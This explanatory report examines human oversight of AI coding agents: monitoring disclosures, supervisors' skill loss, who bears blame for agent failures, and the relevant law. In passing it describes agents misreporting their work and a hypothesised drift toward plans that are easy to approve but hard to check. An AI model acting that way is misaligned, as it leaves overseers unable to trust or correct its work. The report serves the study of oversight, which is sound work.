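Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how well they oversee their internal agents, including their ability to see what agents do on their systems and to intervene. Anthropic includes a snapshot of its own figures, along with measures of how much AI research its agents perform and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.

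Outside evaluators matter because a company can choose flattering measures without publishing anything false. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined what companies had disclosed about monitoring that takes place after an agent has acted. GovAI knew of only two companies that had published anything about it, Anthropic and OpenAI.

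Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged transcripts of simulated attacks, but not how often those transcripts reached a person. Later filters can discard transcripts that the first monitor flagged. If that monitor flags 90% of attacks and the later filters keep 60% of those, people see only 54% of attacks. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

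GovAI recommends that companies report what share of their models' output they monitor in each kind of use, and what share of simulated attacks reaches human review. How soon a person reviews the output also matters. If an agent makes a faulty change at 2 a.m. and a person sees the transcript at 9 a.m., the company can repair the change before many users notice, but it can't take back a message the agent sent to users.

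## Keeping the ability to judge

Someone reading an agent's transcript can repair a faulty change only if they recognise the fault. Most people who supervise agents today learned to recognise faults by writing and repairing code themselves, work they now delegate. They may lose the skill without practice, and people who start their careers with agents may never acquire it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

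Psychologists noticed this problem in factories and cockpits decades ago. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

Taking over an automated plant can be harder than running it by hand all along. After years of only watching, a formerly skilled operator may overshoot, correct and overshoot again like a beginner, instead of moving the process to a new level in a few smooth steps. They may not know whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own correction. They also have no detailed picture of what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one.

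Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

In software, an agent might fix a hundred ordinary bugs, then pass the one it can't fix to a programmer who hasn't fixed an ordinary bug for a year. The programmer usually has more time than a plant operator, because the team can often restore the previous version during the investigation, but the programmer still has to understand the fault. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

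### Complacency and what airlines did about it

Skilled people can also develop automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency and found that it occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. A developer who writes a specification while five agents work in the background is in much the same position as the people in those experiments.

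*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the benefit of giving control back to the operator from time to time as well established. Aviation adopted a similar idea for a different reason. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that manual flying errors had increased, and encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Pilots also practise emergencies in simulators.

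A 2014 study by Casner and colleagues suggests that thinking skills fade most. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and hand control were rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. This is discouraging for programmers, because their work consists almost entirely of this kind of thinking.

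### Experiments with programmers

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand code that an agent wrote for them. They had 54 computer science students build a browser game, a version of noughts and crosses on a larger board. Half used an agent that edited the code directly. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The students did not know they would later answer questions about their code and extend it.

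The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then did worse on most of the questions about their own code:

| Question | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent snippets is in your code? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

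Guessing would score 50% on the snippet question, so the agent users barely recognised their own code. But that question mostly tests memory, which a supervisor doesn't need. Predicting the effect of a change is closer to a supervisor's job, and the groups did equally well on the questions that tested this. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy.

Everyone then had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way of winning, using only the chatbot. The agent users did about as well as the others, so they had lost most of their earlier lead. Balepur and colleagues estimate that starting with better code raised the agent users' score by about 18 percentage points, while understanding the code less lowered it by about 20. These estimates are less certain than the comparison between the groups, because the researchers could randomly assign the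 tool but not how well people understood the code.

Using an AI assistant may also make it harder to learn something new. *How AI impacts skill formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior software engineers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The assistant saved only about two minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving was small partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

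Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% and took about two and a half minutes longer. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about the result averaged 86%. The groups are tiny, and the more curious engineers may have learned more with any tool.

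*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. Some of them may have asked because they were weaker at the puzzles to begin with.

Participants in all three experiments lost access to the AI before the final test. People seldom lose that access at work, where a developer who doesn't understand a fault can ask another agent to explain it. The experiments therefore don't show whether people who understand their code less also miss more of an agent's mistakes when they still have AI help. The weak scores on finding errors are a reason to suspect that they do.

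### What Anthropic's engineers noticed

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. They worried that by relying on Claude they may lose the coding skills they need to supervise it, which the company calls the "paradox of supervision".

One engineer said that somebody who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but learns how the system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer fixes the bug without learning this. As an example of why the knowledge matters, a security engineer described a solution Claude had proposed that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and said it took experience to see the danger.

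Others were less worried. Some said that testing ideas faster had helped them learn, and one admitted to losing skills but expected to recover them if needed. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), a later survey of 331 Microsoft developers, found that 36.9% described taking on work that had previously been beyond them. Both groups may be right, since people can gain breadth while losing depth. Neither survey tested skills, and Anthropic's staff were not anonymous when they answered questions about their employer's product.

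### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" and blames much of this on how agents are designed. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal, approve actions, check results and foresee harm while the agent produces more text than anyone can follow. Developers measure agents by speed and completed tasks, and expect users to oversee them with little help. Users then approve things quickly and practise less, which leaves them less able to judge the next request.

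The paper also describes how training could make the problem worse. If a company treats approval as a sign of good work, and a tired user approves a smoothly written but mistaken plan, the next model would learn to write smooth plans that are easier to approve and harder to check. The paper doesn't measure whether this happens.

The slogan is stronger than the evidence supports. Most of the experiments studied people who had AI do a task for them, not people who examined its work closely. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the seven agent users who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through automatically. The file-by-file reviewers also knew more about web programming at the start, so reviewing may not explain the whole gap. Still, careful oversight may preserve more understanding than careless oversight does.

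Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of support:

| Support | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | People record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Better choice of decisions | The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all of it for review at once |
| Monitoring of oversight | The company checks whether review time stays flat as the work gets more complex |
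| Training | People regularly do the underlying task without AI |
| Scheduling | People take breaks, share long shifts and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The person who approves the work does not benefit from its approval |

Many teams would have to change a lot to follow the last of these. In the GitHub projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the developer who started the agent was the only person to examine two in five of its pull requests, and that developer usually wants the work finished.

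Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to rank people. They also recommend planting errors in agents' work, but Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to make a machine fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cites an experiment in which a computer aid made results worse because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. Planted errors should therefore be rare enough that reviewers don't start redoing all of the agent's work.

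Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect the problem to fade as users adapt, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to settle into good habits. That is plausible, but such rapid change would also make it harder to know which habits to teach.

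### People stopped reading machine code

Programmers have lost skills like these before and still produced working software. Few can now write machine instructions or manage a computer's memory by hand, because programming languages do both for them. One Anthropic engineer was glad to have learned such low-level techniques but no longer cared about using them. Another objected that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will one day go back to how it was. If they are right, supervisors should practise judging products and can let their coding skills lapse, as earlier programmers did with machine instructions.

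In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, people outside software succeeded nearly as often as programmers, and knowledge of the subject mattered more than a background in coding. So an accountant who supervises payroll software probably needs to keep up their knowledge of payroll more than their Python skills.

But a compiler starts from an exact program, which programmers can still read even if they never look at the machine instructions. Suppose someone tells an agent to "remind customers who haven't paid within 30 days". The agent has to decide whether to count from the invoice or from the delivery, and the code may be the only record of its choice. If nobody reads the code, people may not realise there was a choice.

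Compilers are also easier to trust because millions of programs pass through the same one. Users find its faults, and one repair helps everybody. An agent writes a new program each time, and may write two different programs for the same request. Even for compilers, trust took decades to establish. Ferris and Bonilla trace this history from the FORTRAN compiler of 1957. A proof that a compiler for simple arithmetic was correct followed in 1967 and standard test programs in 1973, but a proof for a realistic compiler came only in 2009.

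The most important difference between relying on agents and relying on a compiler is what happens after a failure. When a program goes wrong, the programmer looks for the mistake in the source code and almost never has to repair the machine instructions. Agents still get stuck or misreport their work, and then somebody may have to work on the code directly. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) compares behaviour that no maintainer can explain to a debt, which comes due when the system fails and nobody can work out why.

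As agents improve, the comparison with compilers will become more accurate, because people will have to step in less often. But as long as they sometimes do, Bainbridge's last irony applies, and the person who steps in will have had even less practice.

### Where future supervisors will come from

One senior engineer at Anthropic felt safe using Claude because they had learned to program "the hard way" and so usually knew what the answer should look like. They would have worried more at the start of their career.

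New programmers used to learn from simple tasks that agents now do, and from asking colleagues. Several people at Anthropic said that juniors now took their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad about this, but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster. Juniors may still miss questions they didn't know to ask, which an experienced colleague might have raised.

There may also be fewer juniors. Anthropic's chief executive has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). The article contrasts this with the company's own research, which found AI taking over parts of jobs more than whole ones. But companies can lose their future supervisors by hiring fewer beginners, even if they dismiss no one. *Working with AI*, Anthropic's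 study of 58 companies that use Claude, reported less hiring.

If a company stopped hiring junior engineers, the damage would take years to appear. Suppose it needs 20 senior engineers and loses two a year. Juniors take six years to become senior and half of them leave before then, so the company has to hire four juniors a year. If it stops in 2027, it still has enough senior engineers until 2033, when it is two short. If it starts hiring again that year, the new juniors won't be ready until 2039, and by then it will have lost 12 of the 20 without replacing them. It could recruit senior engineers from other companies, but only if those companies had kept training juniors. Better agents might also reduce the number it needs, but a company that stops hiring in 2027 is relying on this years in advance.

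Companies will find it harder to tell which juniors are learning, because someone who understands the work and someone who doesn't can produce the same code with AI. Yao (*When the Scaffold Stays On*, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, some of whom also qualified for supervised, in-person contests that ban AI. The results fit the idea that people who use AI alongside practice qualify for these contests, while those who use it instead of practice don't. Employers could likewise assess some work done without AI when deciding who is ready to supervise agents.

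Nobody yet knows how much skill the next generation is losing, if any. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning but only on a small scale, while companies' usage data cover millions of people but show only how they use skills they already have.

### Practice, explanations and incidents

Asking people to explain a change before they accept it has the most direct evidence. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) divided 78 novices into three equal groups and had them build a course-scheduling app. One group worked by hand, another used AI freely, and the third used AI with a plug-in that blocked each sizeable piece of AI-written code until the person had explained why it worked. A second model judged the explanations. Everyone then had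 30 minutes without AI to repair a fault the researcher had put into their app.

| Group | Average building time | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 88 minutes | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| AI without explanations | 48 minutes | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| AI with explanations | 65 minutes | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The explanations added about a third to the building time, but people who gave them still finished well ahead of those who worked by hand. The people working by hand had met only 42% of the requirements when their time ran out. The finished apps scored about the same with and without explanations.

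However, the plug-in's questions may have prepared participants for the particular fault in the test. The plug-in repeatedly prompted them to explain how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data the app tracks, and the fault was a state update that failed. The participants were also novices, and 72% of those who had to explain their code found it annoying at first. Under deadline pressure, an experienced developer might have another agent write the explanation. A team could limit the requirement to changes where a mistake would be serious, and have people explain those changes to a colleague.

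The evidence for regular practice without agents comes mainly from other fields. Returning control to operators reduces complacency, and the programmers who worked without AI in these experiments generally understood more. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Similarly, some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve a problem themselves even when they know Claude could do it. None of these studies shows how much practice a supervisor of agents needs. The pilots' results suggest spending the time on diagnosis, since the ability to type code probably fades least.

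Rotating people through incidents, so that everyone takes a turn at finding out why a live system failed, has less support. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks, but mainly to prevent fatigue, and they don't test it. The case for rotating people through incidents rests on Bainbridge's observation that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice at controlling the plant and thinking about it. A team whose software rarely fails can't offer much practice, and a beginner who takes charge of a serious failure may prolong it.

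Replaying old failures on a copy of the system would be safer, as when pilots rehearse emergencies in a simulator. People could try to find the cause without an agent and then compare their answer with the known cause. But people can't rehearse faults they haven't imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems instead of a fixed response to each failure. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

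## Who answers when an agent's work fails

Even a well-trained, experienced supervisor may be blamed for a fault they had no time to look for. When a programmer writes code that leaks customers' addresses, the company can usually find out who wrote it, who approved it and who managed them both. If an agent wrote the code, one person may have set the goal, another may have approved the result without reading it, and a third may have decided that nobody needed to read it.

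### Four kinds of responsibility

People use "responsible" to mean at least four things. It can mean doing the work, as the agent does. It can mean controlling the work, which people do if they can set its limits, stop it or undo it. It can mean being the person who answers for the work inside the organisation, perhaps with consequences for their own position. It can also mean being liable in law, which applies to a person or company if a court or regulator can make them pay or change what they do.

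A freelance programmer who writes code by hand usually has all four. Using agents separates them, because an agent does the work and an action classifier takes over some of the control, but neither can lose a job or pay damages.

### One leak, followed through a company

Suppose an online shop has a slow order-history page, and a product manager tells an agent to make it load in under a second. The agent saves a copy of each finished page so the shop doesn't have to rebuild it, but fails to keep a separate copy for each customer. For six hours, some customers see other people's names, home addresses and purchases. Every test had passed, because each test signed in as only one customer.

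An engineer had approved the change without reading it. She had 40 pull requests to review that day, which would have allowed at most 12 minutes for each if she had done nothing else for eight hours. Her manager's policy let engineers approve any change under 50 lines once the tests passed.

| Party | What they controlled | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | The goal and its limits | Asking for speed without mentioning that the page shows private data |
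| Approving engineer | Whether this change went live | Ignoring any warning sign she saw |
| Engineering manager | The review policy and each engineer's workload | Sorting changes by length instead of by the harm they could do |
| Company | Staffing, budgets and access to customers' data | Exposing the data, and repairing the harm |
| Agent's supplier | The model and the tool's built-in safeguards | Any failure to do what it promised |

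Inside the company, the manager is most responsible for the failure, because the manager chose a policy that meant nobody would read a short change to a page full of personal data. But the approval is recorded under the engineer's name, so anyone who starts from the record will find her first.

Responsibility could shift if the facts were different. If the engineer had an hour to review the change and a note that it affected customers' data, she should answer for skipping the review. If she had asked for fewer pull requests and the manager had refused, the manager would bear more of the responsibility. If the supplier had advertised a check that catches this kind of leak, and the check never ran, the shop would have a complaint against the supplier. The company can tell these cases apart only if it records what the engineer saw, how long she had the change open and how many other changes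 were waiting.

The customers don't need to settle any of this. They gave their addresses to the shop. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, a company that decides how to use personal data must protect it with suitable security measures, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

### The nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the engineer, as the nearest human operator, might take the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

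One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe that later started the accident. A presidential commission described these wider problems but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

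In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The plane's angle to the airflow then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and mentioned further down that Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts, though not yet on this plane.

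Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes and that automation has made flying much safer. She objects that "human error" in accident reports generally means the operator's error and leaves out the people who designed and managed the system.

In her account of how regulators certify autopilots, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. By the same standard, a coding tool that shows a permission prompt before it deletes a database has done what its maker promised. If the user clicks "approve", the mistake looks like the user's alone, even though most of the testers in Anthropic's study also approved a dangerous command.

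Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed the technician that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could hardly have known, and that the public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A moral crumple zone is more likely when an accident gets wide publicity before anyone understands it. The shop would therefore be wise to examine its review policy before it tells anyone that an engineer made a mistake.

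Elish's cases show how operators can take the blame unfairly even when nobody plans it. They can't show how often this happens, because she chose famous accidents and studied public perceptions of blame rather than court rulings.

### Whether oversight rules make anything safer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examines 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm a government uses to make decisions. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because an agency can answer objections to a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person has the final word. If the algorithm then hurts someone, the front-line employee gets the blame, while the agency that chose it and the company that sold it escape responsibility.

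*Green* (Hindi, 2025) gives a practical reason why oversight fails: overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. The shop's engineer was in the same position.

Green would require an agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this case before the agency could go ahead.

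A company could apply the first half of this to its own review policy. Before adopting the 50-line rule, the shop's manager could have planted a privacy fault in each of 20 short changes and counted how many the engineers caught. If they caught only two, the manager could no longer tell customers that "an engineer approves every change" as evidence that the changes were safe.

Green's pessimism only partly applies to software. Programmers can test a change, watch it in use and often undo it, whereas an official who refuses someone a benefit may never learn whether the refusal was right. People also exercise more judgement in some tasks than in others. For example, Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands.

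His alternative needs competent people too. A committee that approves review policies can become as tired and trusting as an engineer who approves code, but it has fewer decisions to make and can spend a day on one policy that will affect thousands of changes.

### A named person who can stop the work

Companies would probably make matters worse if they stopped naming a person to answer for an agent's work, since five engineers who share a queue can each assume that another has looked at the risky change. Teams of agents have the same problem, and naming a safety lead helped them. Elish, a critic of human oversight, still considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, because society can't hold a machine to account in a way that serves justice.

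The named person needs real power, though. Tony Bader, a company executive writing in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), points out that a signature identifies who was accountable but not who shaped the decision. If software chose the options, summarised the evidence and set a default, it had shaped much of the decision before anyone signed. He recommends giving employees access to alternatives, enough evidence to assess a recommendation and a workable way to challenge it. He also wants companies to learn from rejected recommendations and near misses instead of counting them as inefficiency.

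For the shop's engineer, this would mean:

- **Time:** few enough pull requests that she can read the risky ones.
- **Information:** a summary that tells her the change affects a page with personal data, and whether any test used two customers at once.
- **Authority:** the power to halt a release without asking the product manager who is waiting for it, and without a mark against her if the change turns out to be harmless.

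The accidents Elish describes show why one of these can't replace another. The operators at Three Mile Island could shut off the pumps but had false information about the water. US aviation rules give the pilot in command "final authority" over the aircraft. Such authority would have been little use to the crew of Flight 447, who didn't understand what the plane was doing and crashed 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

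Sometimes a company can't give its reviewers enough time to read every change. If it wants agents to merge 500 changes a day and employs three reviewers, it shouldn't pretend that the reviewers answer for each one. The person who decided to release unread code should answer for that decision and for the tests and limits that replaced human review. StrongDM's rules are at least clear enough that nobody there could mistake an approval for a careful review.

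### The EU's oversight rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these conditions legal duties, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such a system or sell it under their own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also help the overseer "remain aware" of automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

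Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Both articles put the legal duty on the provider or deployer, which is usually a company, and not on the employee who oversees the system.

Neither article applies yet. Both should have taken effect for many systems in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. The new dates depend on how people use the system:

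| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before its compliance date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists many other amendments but none to the oversight duties themselves.

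#### Most internal software work is outside

An agent that speeds up a shop's website, repairs bugs or updates a library is not a high-risk system under the Act, however much damage its code might do. The classification depends mainly on what people use the system for. An agent that ranks job applicants, for example, is high-risk.

If agents write the code for a recruitment system, the finished system has to meet the Act's high-risk rules even though the coding agents don't. The Act's list of employment uses also includes AI that evaluates workers' performance, so a company that has a model score how carefully each engineer reviews code might bring that model under the rules.

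The European Union's duty on AI literacy, roughly the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly, does cover ordinary coding agents. It has applied since February 2025 to companies that provide or use AI. The EU weakened it in July 2026, so companies no longer have to ensure that their staff reach a sufficient level, but they still have to take measures to support their learning.

#### Whether the overseer could do the job

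Article 26 goes further than most oversight rules because it requires authority and support as well as training, but it sets no limit on workload. Someone who has to check 200 credit decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, however competent they are. A regulator could interpret "necessary support" to include enough time for each decision, and the duty would be much weaker without that interpretation.

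The provision on automation bias looks weak for a different reason. Wu and colleagues' survey of developers suggested that being aware of a problem does not fix it. A deployer that took automation bias seriously would measure how many known errors its overseers catch.

### A chatbot's promise in British Columbia

For companies outside the high-risk rules, older law on negligence and contracts matters more. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small but clear example. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even after travelling. A page linked from that answer gave the opposite rule, and Air Canada refused the refund.

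Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

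Rivers didn't need to find an employee who had written or approved the answer. Holding the airline responsible is sensible because it could test, correct or remove the chatbot, while a customer couldn't know which page to believe. It also avoids a moral crumple zone, at least in law, though the decision didn't cover how the airline treated its own staff afterwards.

The ruling has limited reach. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts, and it concerns a misleading statement rather than an action such as deleting data. Air Canada didn't supply the contract terms it referred to, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether a well-written disclaimer would have protected it. The standard was reasonable care, so a company that could show thorough testing might have a better defence than Air Canada did. Still, the shop in the example shouldn't expect to escape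 a claim by saying that an agent wrote the code.

### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Infocomm Media Development Authority, 2026), which covers ordinary software work as well as sensitive uses, recommends dividing responsibility before anything goes wrong. Leaders decide what agents may do and which data they can reach. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, security teams set basic protections and look for weaknesses, and users follow the policies and report problems. The framework also recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and no wider permissions than the person it acts for.

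The framework gives the example of the accountancy firm PwC in Singapore, whose agents draft sections of internal reports. Specialists check each draft before anyone uses it, a technical team builds and monitors the agents, and a risk team advises on safeguards. A separate "use case owner" answers for whether the agents suit the job and whether humans oversee them appropriately. A role like this would have helped at the shop, where the engineer answered for a change but nobody had to show that the review policy worked.

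IMDA also recommends keeping approval requests short and clear about the risk, and choosing reviewers who know enough to judge the work. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects. If a supervisor is unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

Organisations should track how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond, to check whether oversight still works. Few rejections or very fast responses may mean that people have stopped reading what they approve, but they don't prove it. Setting a target for rejections would produce more of them, whether or not the agents had made more mistakes. The framework does not specify how much time an approver should have.

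In a parliamentary answer in May 2026, Singapore's digital ministry said that organisations should not let agents take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, but this guidance is not binding (MDDI, 2026). A member of parliament had asked what would lead the government to make such rules binding in high-risk sectors. The ministry did not say what would, only that it would keep monitoring how each sector used agents.

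### Who signs for a change

Organisations can set themselves stricter rules than the law does. Every contribution to the kernel (the core) of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, must carry a person's name. According to the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an agent must not add the "Signed-off-by" line. That line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence, and only a person can legally certify this. The person who submits the change must also review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

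It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the rule came out of a 2025 meeting of the kernel's maintainers. They agreed that human accountability was not negotiable and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. Sasha Levin, who pushed for a written policy, did not promise to enforce it. The version in Linux 7.0 also included an instruction for contributors to name the agent and model they had used, but the current document does not.

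Contributors generally have the time, authority and information that this rule assumes. They choose how many changes to submit, and should submit no more than they have time to read. They can hold back their own work, and the maintainers can reject it. The agent supplies some of the information. It must try to reproduce any serious bug it reports, test its fix and state plainly what it couldn't test, and it must never send anything itself. According to the Linux kernel documentation, maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

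Requiring a signature works least well for licensing, because a contributor can read every line and still not know whether the model copied some of it from a program with an incompatible licence. Signing makes them answerable for that risk but doesn't give them a reliable way to detect it.

A company that copied the Linux rule would also have to work at Linux's pace. Anthropic's engineers can't read everything their agents write, so they couldn't truthfully promise to review all of it. The company would have to produce less or limit the promise to certain kinds of code.

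An organisation might require a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change by a junior colleague. Senior engineers are more likely to recognise a dangerous design, and they have the standing to refuse it. But if a team has 16 juniors and 4 seniors, and each junior produces 3.5 pull requests a day, the average in OpenAI's experiment, each senior would have 14 to approve. At half an hour each, the reviews would take seven hours a day, so the seniors would probably only glance at each change before approving it.

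Suppose one in seven of those changes affects payments, logins or personal data. If seniors signed off only those, each would review two a day and could spend an hour on the pair. This rule would have sent the shop's order-history page to someone with time to read it. A rule based on the author's rank and the number of changed lines might not have, because a senior engineer's agent can make the same mistake in a ten-line change.

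### Warranties for code nobody has read

When one company sells software to another, the contract largely determines who pays for a failure. Stanford Law School's analysis of StrongDM considers what happens when agents write the product and no person reads the code. If a hidden error lets an intruder into a customer's systems, the customer could blame the engineers who designed the system of agents, the company whose model wrote the code or the company that sold the product. The analysis argues that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work.

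Some liability rules depend on whether a person checked the work, but not all do. Moffatt could claim from the airline without showing that anyone had looked at the chatbot's answer. A business customer would normally turn first to the company that sold it the software. The harder questions are what counts as reasonable care when nobody reads the code, and how much the seller can recover from its own suppliers.

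Standard contracts leave much of the loss with the buyer. Software companies have long sold their products "as is", with broad disclaimers and limits on what they will pay. Stanford Law School notes that these companies use almost the same wording for software that no person has reviewed.

Suppose the shop bought its order-history page from a software company, and the leak costs the shop $400,000. If the contract limits the seller's liability to one year's fees, $60,000, the shop bears the other $340,000 even if the seller was entirely at fault. The seller's contract with the company that supplies the agent may limit that company's liability in a similar way, so the firm with the most control over the model could pay the least.

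Telling buyers how the software was made wouldn't solve this on its own. A truthful seller would have to say that agents wrote the code, that other agents tested it on copies of the buyer's services, and that it scored above the seller's own threshold. Few purchasing departments could judge whether that was good enough, so they need something they can compare or enforce.

A Stanford Law School analysis suggests that a confident seller might eventually offer a different kind of warranty, based on its test scenario results and how closely its test copies match the real services. The analysis found no seller that had done this. Insurers have no category for software built without human review, and investors might see such a warranty as an unnecessary risk. The old disclaimers suit both groups, even though they contain no useful information about the product.

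A warranty based on a seller's own scores would also reward sellers for choosing easy test scenarios. Buyers could reduce this incentive by adding scenarios that the seller's agents have never seen. In the shop's scenario, two customers would open their order histories at the same moment, and the contract could make the seller pay the full cost if either customer ever saw the other's address.

IMDA recommends that buyers settle duties on security, performance and data protection in the contract, and ask suppliers for records of what their agents do. If a supplier refuses, the buyer can choose another or keep the supplier's agents away from sensitive data. A small shop may have little bargaining power over a large AI company's standard terms, but it can decide which data the agent's code can reach.
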